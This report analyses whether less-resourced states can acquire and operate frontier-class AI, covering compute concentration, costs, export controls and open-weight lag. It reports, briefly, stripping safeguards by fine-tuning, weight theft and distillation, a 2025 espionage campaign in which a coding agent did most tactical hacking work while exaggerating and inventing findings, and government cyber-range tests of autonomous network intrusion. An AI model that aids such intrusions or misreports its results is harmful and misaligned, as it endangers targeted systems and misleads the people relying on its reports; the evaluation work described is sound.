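# Can less-resourced states obtain, adapt and run frontier-class AI models?

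## What the question means and what a government would need

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call these two countries "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Many dependent states are short of money, advanced chips or people who can run such models. Whether their governments can obtain a model close to the best in existence, adapt it and keep it working depends partly on technology and partly on trade, law and staffing.

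The question also matters for security, because a model that can summarise letters can also summarise intercepted ones. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists signal detection, target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms as possible military uses. The agency also acknowledges that nobody knows how much freely available models add to what foreign militaries could do without them.

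### Weights, and who holds them

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The numbers then stay fixed, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

The file is easier to copy than to use. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk and would take under three days to download over a 100-megabit connection. To run the model at that precision, a government would need the memory of twenty H200s, a data-centre chip from the US firm Nvidia, for the weights alone.

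An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though its training data and code may stay private. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells online access, usually through a programming interface (API). A government that rents a closed model needs no special hardware, but the developer can monitor its use and cut it off. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. Customers who have done nothing wrong can also lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US developer Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for every customer after the US government required licences for foreign users.

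### What training, fine-tuning and inference consume

Training a model from scratch is the expensive part. The largest AI computing cluster of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A consortium led by the South Korean company SK Telecom used far fewer chips to train A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights. The training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips, or roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, according to the project list in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS defines a "sovereign AI project" as a government-backed effort to build domestic computing, models or data. It judges that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier.

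Fine-tuning takes a trained model's weights and trains them further on a much smaller set of examples, such as court records in Nepali or a particular army's message formats. The model already has its general abilities, so fine-tuning needs far fewer chips for far less time than the original training.

Inference means running a model to get answers. In *Nepal's AI budget*, a column on the country's 2026 budget, Lamichhane (2026) describes inference as cheap, fast and low-power, and argues that Nepal should build for it rather than compete in training models. The advice seems sound, but the description fits small models better than large ones. A model the size of Kimi K3 occupies twenty chips whether it serves one analyst or several hundred, and the government must pay for them every month for as long as the service runs.

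### Where the computing power is

According to CNAS, 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI is in the United States and China. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity, although it thought the distribution representative, and it has since retired the dataset. Construction in the Gulf may also have shifted the shares by a few points. Even so, all other countries together had roughly a tenth, and the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) finds that high-income countries dominate AI computing infrastructure.

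This concentration more or less rules out training at the frontier for a poor state, but it matters much less for running a model that somebody else has trained. The South Korean consortium's 1,536 chips were under 1 per cent of what Colossus had in early 2025, and inference for a few government offices needs only a small fraction of those chips.

### "Frontier-class" depends on the date

In this report, a frontier-class model is one no more than about a year behind the best existing model on broad measures of capability. The definition is relative because a fixed standard would be out of date within months. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise tie "frontier" to the time of writing.

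Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, was close to the best closed models when it was released in July 2024. To count as frontier-class in late 2026, it would have to perform about as well as the best models of late 2025, and it falls far short. Yet Llama models are still the most common starting point for national models. CNAS finds that 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their base model use Llama. A government can therefore hold a model's weights, fine-tune them and give the result a national name without having a frontier-class model.

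The relative standard matters where two sides compete, for instance when one side's model looks for software flaws that the other side's model has to find first. It probably doesn't matter for translation, document sorting or routine checks of computer logs, since an old model can still do everything it did when it was released. Under this standard, an army that uses a 2024 model counts as a case of military AI use, but not as evidence that frontier-class models have spread.

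### Which states count as less-resourced

In this report, a less-resourced state is short of at least two of three things: money, advanced chips and AI specialists. These states vary, and treating them as one group hides what holds each of them back.

Sanctions isolate some less-resourced states. North Korea cannot openly buy advanced chips, and US export controls bar their export to Iran. Iran is only partly isolated, because it has large engineering faculties and more contact with the outside world. There are no public figures for how many such chips either government has. A bigger budget would be of limited help to these states, because sellers may refuse to supply them.

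Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea face few legal barriers of that kind, but they lack money and, above all, experienced staff. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists all three among the ten countries that first entered the CNAS index in the first half of 2026. Their plans are at an early stage. Nepal's budget speech of May 2026 promised a national AI computing centre at Syuchatar in Kathmandu, but reports of its size differ. Ekantipur's *Government announces to usher Nepal into the AI era* (2026) gives the number of AI processors as "thousands", while Lamichhane's column gives it as "hundreds".

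The Gulf monarchies are not less-resourced, but they make a useful comparison because they have money and chips but are short of specialists at home. Where one of them gets stuck, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. The CNAS list includes a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a shared computing project at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. Despite its spending, the United Arab Emirates still relies on American chips and on much American hardware expertise, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, and it accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return.

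### Obtaining, adapting and operating a model

A government can download an open-weight model in a few days with one engineer, an internet connection and a few disks. It can also rent a closed model immediately with an account and a budget, steal weights if it has skilled intruders, or train its own model on a stronger model's answers.

Adapting a model costs somewhat more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning a national model costs single-digit millions of dollars, but all their cost figures are their own rough order-of-magnitude estimates, in a draft that has not been peer reviewed. CNAS counts model projects with as little as $250,000 of public money, so some efforts evidently cost much less. A government can rent the chips abroad for the few weeks it needs them. Good training examples are harder to get, because someone who knows the language or the military subject has to collect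 and check them, which probably takes longer than the training.

Operating the models is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure able to serve models to government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that testing the models and employing people to run them would cost tens of millions a year. Lamichhane estimates that the chips go out of date in three or four years, so a government would have to keep replacing them. The infrastructure also needs power all year, and Nepal imports electricity from India in winter despite its hydropower.

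Skilled staff may well be the tightest limit. Nepal's budget offers fellowships to fifteen Nepali experts abroad, which Lamichhane, a columnist making a case, calls a kind gesture and not a workforce. An official document from a country in a similar position makes a similar point. The *National Sovereign Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Strategy* (2026) from Papua New Guinea's Department of ICT, which the government released as a draft in March 2026, plans to fine-tune open models instead of building frontier models from scratch. It warns that lasting success depends on "local technical capability, not infrastructure procurement alone", and the skills it lists include data engineering, cloud administration, cybersecurity and AI operations. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people but had one in five of its generative-AI job vacancies, by the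 count in the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

### Five levels of evidence

Governments announce AI projects long before anything works, and they have reasons to exaggerate in public and to keep quiet about espionage. This section therefore grades claims that a state "has" advanced AI on the five levels below, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the government has | What would prove it |
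|---|---|---|
| Rented access | Use of a model that someone else runs | A contract, a tender, or a provider's report on the accounts |
| Possession of weights | Its own copy of the file | A published national version, a credible statement that names the base model, or forensic traces of a theft |
| Demonstration | A model that performs on a chosen occasion | A test or broadcast that outsiders can examine, with some sign of which model is running and where |
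| Routine operation | A service that staff use week after week | Usage figures, upkeep budgets, or consistent accounts from users over months |
| Military or intelligence use | A model at work in real operations | Captured equipment, internal documents, traces in an intrusion, or a detailed attribution by a provider or intelligence service |

An announcement on its own reaches none of these levels. A chatbot that answers questions on state television reaches only "demonstration", even in a military setting. Papua New Guinea's data centre shows that even a project with real partners can take a long time. On 30 March 2026, Kumul Consolidated Holdings' *Papua New Guinea Advances with Launch of First Sovereign AI Data Centre* (2026) reported that the telecoms company Telikom had "officially pre-launched" the centre. In August, NBC PNG's *SoE Minister Duma to unveil PNG's Sovereign Cloud and AI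 Datacenter* (2026) gave 21 August as the date of the official inauguration. Neither event shows that a large model is in use there.

The method note for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets out a comparable scale, which sorts projects into announced, in procurement, in development and operational, and grades the sources for each from A to C. The index excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial access. That makes sense for a study of domestic capability, but it leaves out almost all rented models, which matter for intelligence work. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the Chinese state-sponsored group that ran an AI-driven espionage campaign in 2025 used Anthropic's commercial coding agent and never needed the weights. A state can thus reach the highest level while skipping the ones in between, so a fair record has to note both how a government gets its model and what it does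 with it.

The record is also biased toward cases where hackers used a provider's hosted model. Anthropic could detect that campaign because the hackers were its customers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have seen the activity. The lack of reports of such use is therefore only weak evidence that it is not happening.

### Counting cases, and counting the states that could have been cases

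A base rate is the share of comparable cases in which something has happened. Forecasters use it as a starting point before they look at the details of a new case. Calculating it requires both the number of states that have done the thing in question and the number that could have done it. Discussions of AI and security often leave out the second number.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 130 less-resourced states had put a frontier-class model to military use. That is about 4 per cent. If only 20 of the 130 had the electricity, the staff and a military reason to try, the rate among those 20 would be 25 per cent. Which rate to use depends on whether the question is about any less-resourced state or only those that already have the means and the motive.

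Published counts seldom fit either question exactly. CNAS finds sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, about one in three worldwide, but these include wealthy countries such as Japan and Germany. The count includes plans that may never materialise, and it treats a data centre the same as a model. A state that could first download a frontier-class model in 2025 has also had far less opportunity to deploy one than it would have after ten years, so a low count in late 2026 could mean that deployment is hard or only that states have had little time.

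## Four views of how far frontier-class models will spread

Analysts disagree about what holds poorer states back, so they read the short record of those states' AI use differently. Some look at the falling price of building or copying a model and conclude that spread is nearly unavoidable. Others look at the ministries and armies that would have to put a model to work. A third group looks at the two governments that could stop new models from reaching anyone else. A fourth thinks the best model matters much less than what an army can do with an ordinary one. Few analysts hold only one of these views.

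### Spread is close to unavoidable

Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, its publisher cannot withdraw it from circulation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says such models have "no undo button". Anyone can copy the weights and pass them on, and users can remove the built-in safeguards with some further training. Licences offer little protection. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though Meta's terms prohibited military use.

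Training a model of a given quality would keep getting cheaper even if nobody published any weights. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain falls like this with a simple model. When a developer spends an amount *i* on computing, the price of hardware determines how many operations *b* that money buys, so *b* = *f_h*(*i*). The quality of the algorithms determines the performance *p* that those operations produce, so *p* = *f_a*(*b*). Combining the two gives *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), a relationship between money and performance that they call compute efficiency.

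The cost of a fixed result falls as chips and algorithms improve. AI chips have doubled the operations they deliver per dollar about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 the computing needed for image recognition halved every nine months with better algorithms. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or about 160 over four years, which is fairly close to the actual 200-fold fall.

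The improvement has two consequences, which Pilz and colleagues stress occur together. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, so the actors already ahead advance further. They illustrate this with a "Capability X" that a model acquires once its performance passes some threshold. At first nobody can train such a model. After one round of improvement the largest investor can, after another a mid-sized company can, and eventually an individual with a small budget can. By then the largest investor has reached a level of performance that the other two can't.

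Suppose efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year and one developer spends 100 times as much as another. The smaller developer then needs about 3.6 years to match any level the larger one has reached (3.6 to the power of 3.6 is roughly 100). If the larger developer spends ten times as much, the wait is about 1.8 years. These figures assume that both budgets stay fixed, which favors the smaller developer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the larger developer's spending keeps growing at that pace and the smaller developer's stays fixed, the wait gets longer by almost a year every year.

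This matters a lot for less-resourced states, because "frontier-class" means within about a year of the best. On the same assumptions, a state that trains its own models would have to keep spending more than a quarter of what the leaders spend to stay within a year of them. No poor state can do that. The access effect therefore gives these states yesterday's capabilities at a falling price, which is useful but isn't the same as frontier-class AI. (The efficiency figures come from image recognition, so the exact numbers for language models will differ.)

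When a developer publishes a model's weights, followers no longer have to pay to train their own. Pilz and colleagues first assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves, then drop this assumption later in the paper to discuss rented access, published weights and industrial espionage. A country like Nepal would have to rely almost entirely on these exceptions. Any claim that frontier-class models will reach poor states therefore depends on someone else releasing the weights or failing to protect them.

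In *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, Choussat (2025) argues that such releases and failures become more likely as training gets cheaper. He compares AI with cryptography. AI models, like codes, are expensive to design and almost free to copy. In the 1940s a single codebreaking machine cost the US Navy $50,000, and the computers that later replaced such machines cost millions, so a few governments could keep most of the field to themselves. In the late 1970s academic researchers published strong encryption methods of their own. Computers then became cheap enough for anyone to use these methods, and by about 2000 the US government could no longer enforce its controls.

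Cheaper training also lets more companies develop powerful models, and each one is another target for thieves and another developer that might choose to publish its model. Most of these companies would have weaker security than the leading laboratories, and a single theft is enough because nobody can retrieve a copied file. *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* also forecasts that a leading laboratory could afford to train a model that matches human scientists by the early 2030s, and that the price of a comparable model would fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of the next decade. That forecast depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing such a model needs, so it is more an illustration of the mechanism than evidence for it. Know-how may spread even faster than hardware prices fall. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, another essay on the forum, argues that AI techniques are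 usually simple once discovered.

Most of these people claim something a little weaker than "unavoidable". In a reply to a reader, Choussat explains that when he calls proliferation the default outcome, he means the outcome without much government intervention, and he thinks the United States and China will probably cooperate to prevent it. Özcan and colleagues propose rules under which developers would publish a model only after showing it was safe, which would make little sense if publication were inevitable.

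A more cautious version comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth having. A government that wants to keep the capability from some of them has more actors to watch, until enforcement may cost more than it can sustain. Export controls and similar tools mostly affect actors for whom the value and cost are nearly equal, and they delay the spread of the technology without stopping it permanently. Sytsma adds that the other inputs needed to cause harm with a model may stay scarce after models become easy to obtain.

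### Possession is not capability

The history of cryptography also offers some evidence against fast spread, because it shows that a method can be public for over a decade before most people can use it. Researchers published RSA, the best-known of the new encryption methods, in the late 1970s, but ordinary users didn't have computers that could run it until the early 1990s. According to Choussat, the delay nearly bankrupted the company trying to sell it.

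The political scientist Michael Horowitz built a general theory of such delays in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory explains which states take up a major military innovation by whether they can meet its financial and organisational requirements. The financial requirement depends on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry has already paid for the underlying technology. The organisational requirement depends on how much an armed force has to change its training, careers and habits of command to use the innovation well. Horowitz expects organisations to change more easily if they spend a lot on experimentation, define their purpose broadly and are young enough that no powerful group inside them depends on the old way of fighting.

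Aircraft carriers demanded both kinds of capacity. The ships were very expensive, and navies whose senior officers had made their careers on battleships had to reorganise themselves around aircraft. Very few managed it. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs almost nothing, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while many younger groups did. That pattern would be hard to explain if money were the only barrier.

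Horowitz's theory would suggest that states will adopt AI quickly for office assistance and slowly for the uses that matter most in war. A downloaded model costs little because commercial firms have already paid to develop it, but how much an organisation has to change depends on the use. An intelligence service can give its analysts a translation tool without changing much about how it works. If it wants a model to choose which networks to attack, it has to connect the model to classified data, decide which actions need human approval and retrain the people whose work the model takes over. The theory doesn't imply that poor states always come last, though. A small hacking unit that a government set up five years ago may reorganise itself around AI more readily than a large, established signals agency.

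Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, makes a similar case about hacking in *No Shortcuts* (2022). More than forty states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, but he finds that far fewer can carry out operations that achieve anything. He divides what a programme needs into people, exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation, and he considers people the most important. A working unit needs analysts who find flaws, developers, testers, operators and system administrators, along with linguists, lawyers and planners who know what the operation is for. A government can buy exploits and tools, but Smeets thinks this is no shortcut, because an exploit may stop working as soon as the target updates its software, and then somebody has to find or buy another one and adapt it to the next target.

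On this view, model weights are just another tool. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly call possession of weights necessary but not sufficient for a national fallback. They also report the Tony Blair Institute's judgement that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy available capability, and much less by failing to build their own.

One reply is that an AI model, unlike other tools, can do some of the work of the skilled people a state lacks. A capable model might write new exploits, and it can explain an unfamiliar system to a junior operator or repair the code that connects it to a database. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that skilled labour has been the main limit on the volume of attacks, and that frontier AI is removing that limit. The 2025 espionage campaign seems to support them, since Anthropic estimates that its model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

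That campaign shows that AI lets a skilled team do more, but it leaves open whether AI can replace one. The operators worked for the Chinese state, which has many trained hackers. They built the framework that directed the model, and they had to check its results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. A state with no experienced operators would have had nobody to do that checking. I expect AI's ability to replace a skilled team to depend on the task, because a wrong answer in software testing usually shows up quickly, while a false intelligence report can circulate for months.

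### Producer states decide

In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between most of the world's banks, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is based on episodes like this one. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because connecting is most useful where everyone else is already connected. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions that can use that authority, can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

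Woodward and Rogoyski apply this argument to frontier AI. Here the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. They cite a CNAS count in which all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) come from the United States or China. A provider, or the government with authority over it, can close an account within days, faster than any ministry can buy a replacement. The panopticon effect also applies, because an intelligence service that sends its questions to a foreign model may reveal what it is working on to the model's owner.

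A producer state can also choose whom to exclude. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producer states to use access as a bargaining tool, asking in return for security commitments, favourable purchasing decisions or limits on cooperation with a rival. On this view, a poor state's access to frontier-class AI depends less on its own budget than on its relations with Washington or Beijing. If the producer state cut off access, every ministry in the country would lose it on the same day, however well run, as customers everywhere did in June 2026.

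Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that Washington has several reasons to restrict access. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers, and it may also find flaws that an intelligence agency is keeping secret for its own operations. Weights would be easier to steal from a badly guarded foreign data centre, and many countries haven't begun to think about how to secure one. The motive that worries him most is preventing distillation, in which a rival developer trains its own model on a better model's answers.

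No government can switch off open-weight models that others have already downloaded, but a producer state can stop its firms from publishing new ones. If the frontier keeps moving and no successor appears, a model that trails the best by six months on release will be a year behind six months later. A state relying on it would still have a working model, but no longer a frontier-class one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might restrict future releases, for instance if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. A state that keeps Chinese weights as insurance against American pressure would then depend on China for newer models.

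The weakness in this argument is that two producers, the United States and China, compete. A chokepoint works when nobody else offers the same thing. If the United States restricts its models, Chinese firms have more reason to publish theirs, and vice versa. Farrell and Newman's own framework suggests that states which feel threatened will look for alternatives, and Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny others the use of GPS, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. All three are much richer than Ghana or Nepal, however, and a poor state that wants an alternative mostly has to wait for someone else to build it.

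Restrictions are also expensive for developers. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. He adds that the planned data centres make financial sense only if the firms can sell to the whole world. This gives producer governments a reason to keep restrictions short and narrow. But a firm loses little money if its government excludes only the poorest customers or those already under sanctions, so this incentive protects less-resourced states less than it protects France or Japan.

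Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on software tend to fail eventually, but they argue that the controls fail slowly, and that a state without access for months or years during rapid progress suffers real harm. I find this persuasive for cyber defence, where attackers may keep their access through stolen accounts or open weights while defenders obey the rules. It is less persuasive for tasks that an older model already does well.

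### The frontier is the wrong yardstick

An army comparing faces at a checkpoint with a wanted list doesn't need the best AI in the world. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which face recognition made about one error in a thousand. They call this a performance ceiling. The leaders can still improve their models, but the improvement makes hardly any practical difference, and everyone else catches up.

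Surveillance of this kind is central to the argument of Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) in *Mind the Gap*, which covers what armed forces call ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). They argue that the debate about AI and security has concentrated on the hypothetical danger that a future model will help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, while armed forces already use AI to decide whom to watch and whom to kill. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel has used in Gaza and which are not foundation models. They hold that these systems' errors contributed to a large number of civilian deaths.

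If Khlaaf and colleagues are right, the usual measures of AI power miss most of what matters. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Almost no model passed that threshold at the time of their paper, so the order left out the models that armed forces were adapting. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a model built for one narrow military task can do that task better than a general one. They put much more weight on data. A system that selects targets needs data on who people are, where they go and whom they call. Commercial models are trained on huge collections of text and images that contain such information, which in their view makes the models a link between commercial data and target lists. They therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and they expect little from limits on computing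 or on the release of weights.

The paper describes real deployments, which gives its case a firmer basis than most forecasts have. But its examples come from Israel and the United States, which are rich countries with excellent engineers. A system that picks people out of a population needs years of records on that population, and few poor states have collected them on a similar scale. The examples show that AI well short of the frontier can be used in military operations, but not that a state with little money and few specialists could use it that way. The argument is also in some tension with the paper's own description of these systems as error-prone. An army may adopt a tool that works badly and do terrible damage with it, which is evidence of military use but not of military effectiveness.

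In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim Sang-bae, a professor of international relations at Seoul National University, applies a similar idea to North Korea, which clearly does lack resources. He agrees that the country can't develop cutting-edge models, because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity, but argues that this matters less than South Korean planners had hoped. They had expected their lead in AI to help offset the North's nuclear weapons. A small model can still make a drone, rocket launcher or cruise missile more dangerous, because the weapon already has most of its destructive power and the model only has to improve one step, such as recognising or following a target.

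North Korea reportedly does this kind of work with older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors. Kim describes three outside sources of help: battlefield experience and equipment from Russia, joint research with China, and open-source software that requires no formal transfer. The first two are partnerships with governments, so friendly states have an important role even in his argument. His column relies on reports and on demonstrations that North Korea staged, and neither can show how well the weapons would perform against an enemy who jams signals and hides.

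An enemy's reactions limit how far this argument applies. Pilz and colleagues distinguish tasks with a performance ceiling from zero-sum competition, in which even a slight lead brings most of the reward because the value lies in beating an opponent. Translation has a ceiling, while finding software flaws is a contest. Target recognition probably falls in between, since the other side can change its camouflage once it learns what the software looks for.

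### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement disappears once obtaining a model and using it are treated as separate events. The mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates them to describe how actors acquire AI that its developer has withheld. Each actor has several routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, and each route has a constant chance of success per year. The actor needs only one route to work, so the chances add up. If a route requires several things at once, the actor must wait for the slowest.

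Suppose, for illustration, that a state would wait on average two years for a suitable foreign release, five years for a successful distillation and ten years for a successful theft. The yearly rates are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so the state waits 1.25 years on average for a model and has about an 80 per cent chance of holding one within two years. If the producer states stop publishing weights, the combined rate drops to 0.3, the average wait rises by about two years to 3.3 years, and the chance of holding a model within two years falls to about 45 per cent. Now suppose that the state also needs chips, staff and usable data, and that each takes two years on average and arrives independently of the others. The state will wait about 3.7 years on average until it has all three, even if models are freely available.

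The model only organises the argument, and Commey presents no measurements of the rates for real governments. It does show which facts would settle the matter. The most important is whether developers keep publishing weights close to the frontier, and how far behind those weights are when they appear. A closely related question is how easily an intruder or a rival developer could obtain an unpublished model. Both affect how many routes a state has.

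The size of useful models matters just as much. In slides for the World Bank, Thompson says that a few companies and countries will dominate if advanced capabilities require very large models, but that the technology will spread widely, to both developing countries and criminals, if small models have them too. A state that needs one server instead of a data centre can also manage with fewer staff. Less-resourced states' prospects therefore depend partly on how much hardware and how many people a frontier-class model requires, and on whether the model can do some of its own upkeep.

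The views also differ on what producer governments can stop in practice. These governments can close accounts, but it is less clear that they can keep weights from crossing borders, or that Washington and Beijing would ever restrict their firms at the same time. Finally, the views differ on how much a better model improves military results, and for which tasks. Few people outside governments have good data on that, so this disagreement may last the longest.

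Each position implies a different pattern in the record of what governments do.

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread is close to unavoidable | More states hold recent weights each year, including states under sanctions, and new controls slow this only briefly | Developers stop publishing strong models, thefts stay rare, and the gap to the best closed models widens for several years |
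| Possession is not capability | Many governments hold weights but few run a service week after week, and projects stall over staff and upkeep after the money has arrived | States with hardly any specialists put a downloaded model into routine use within months |
| Producer states decide | Access follows alliances, and states that fall out with a producer lose services or new releases and then fall behind | States that lose access find an equally good replacement within weeks |
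| The frontier is the wrong yardstick | Most confirmed military uses involve small, old or narrow models, and newer models change the results very little | Armies with older models keep losing contests to opponents with newer ones, or poor states start using AI only once they have frontier-class models |

A low number of confirmed deployments is consistent with all four views, so it can't show which is right. Someone who doubts the importance of the frontier, for instance, can say that the count leaves out the systems that matter. The point where a project stopped is more informative. If a government has the weights and the chips but no working service after two years, the likely problem is staff and organisation. If its chip order never received an export licence, the cause lies with a producer state, however good the government's engineers are.

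## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

A state that can't train a frontier-class model can still download one if someone publishes recent enough weights. Analysts usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as a formula. If an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*, the lag is *D* − *T*. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of hard tests from the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. But the best closed model of the time, Anthropic's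 Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag gives the age of the open-weight model's abilities and leaves out how far the leader has moved since.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has recently risen by roughly 15 points a year. If that rise is steady, a four-month lag equals a gap of 5 points (15 × 4/12).

The gap that Epoch AI measured is larger than that. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, but the gap in scores was 8 points, which is over six months of progress at 15 points a year. Much of the mismatch probably comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain,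 it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results and counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on a strict count K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error on both scores are several points wide, so the looser rule may well treat the two as equals.

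### Estimates up to December 2026

Government testers have made similar comparisons for individual models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2 with closed models of similar ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Two newer estimates appear in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026).

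| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available from January 2023 to October 2025, general tests | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January 2026, general tests | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, general tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tests | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
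| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

All of these lags are well under a year, so the best open-weight models count as frontier-class when they come out. It is less clear whether they are catching up. Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap on cyber tasks "real but narrowing", and UK AISI measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026. Barry's October figure is back near the top of the newer range, though it comes from different tests. Epoch AI's average lag on general tests rose slightly.

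The lag also depends on whose models a government will use. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk found nearly all the largest and strongest open-weight models of 2026 to be Chinese. A government that avoided them for political reasons would probably face a lag closer to Ergo's six months than to Kimi K3.1 Pro's three.

### Short hacking tasks and long ones

UK AISI used two kinds of cyber test, and the open-weight models did worse on the longer one. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Their difficulty ranged from the level of a data analyst with little security knowledge to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched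 Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not among the best models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates it.

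UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. But the range results are probably more relevant to a less-resourced state than the short-task results, because when a model stops at step 11, someone has to take over, and these states have few people who could.

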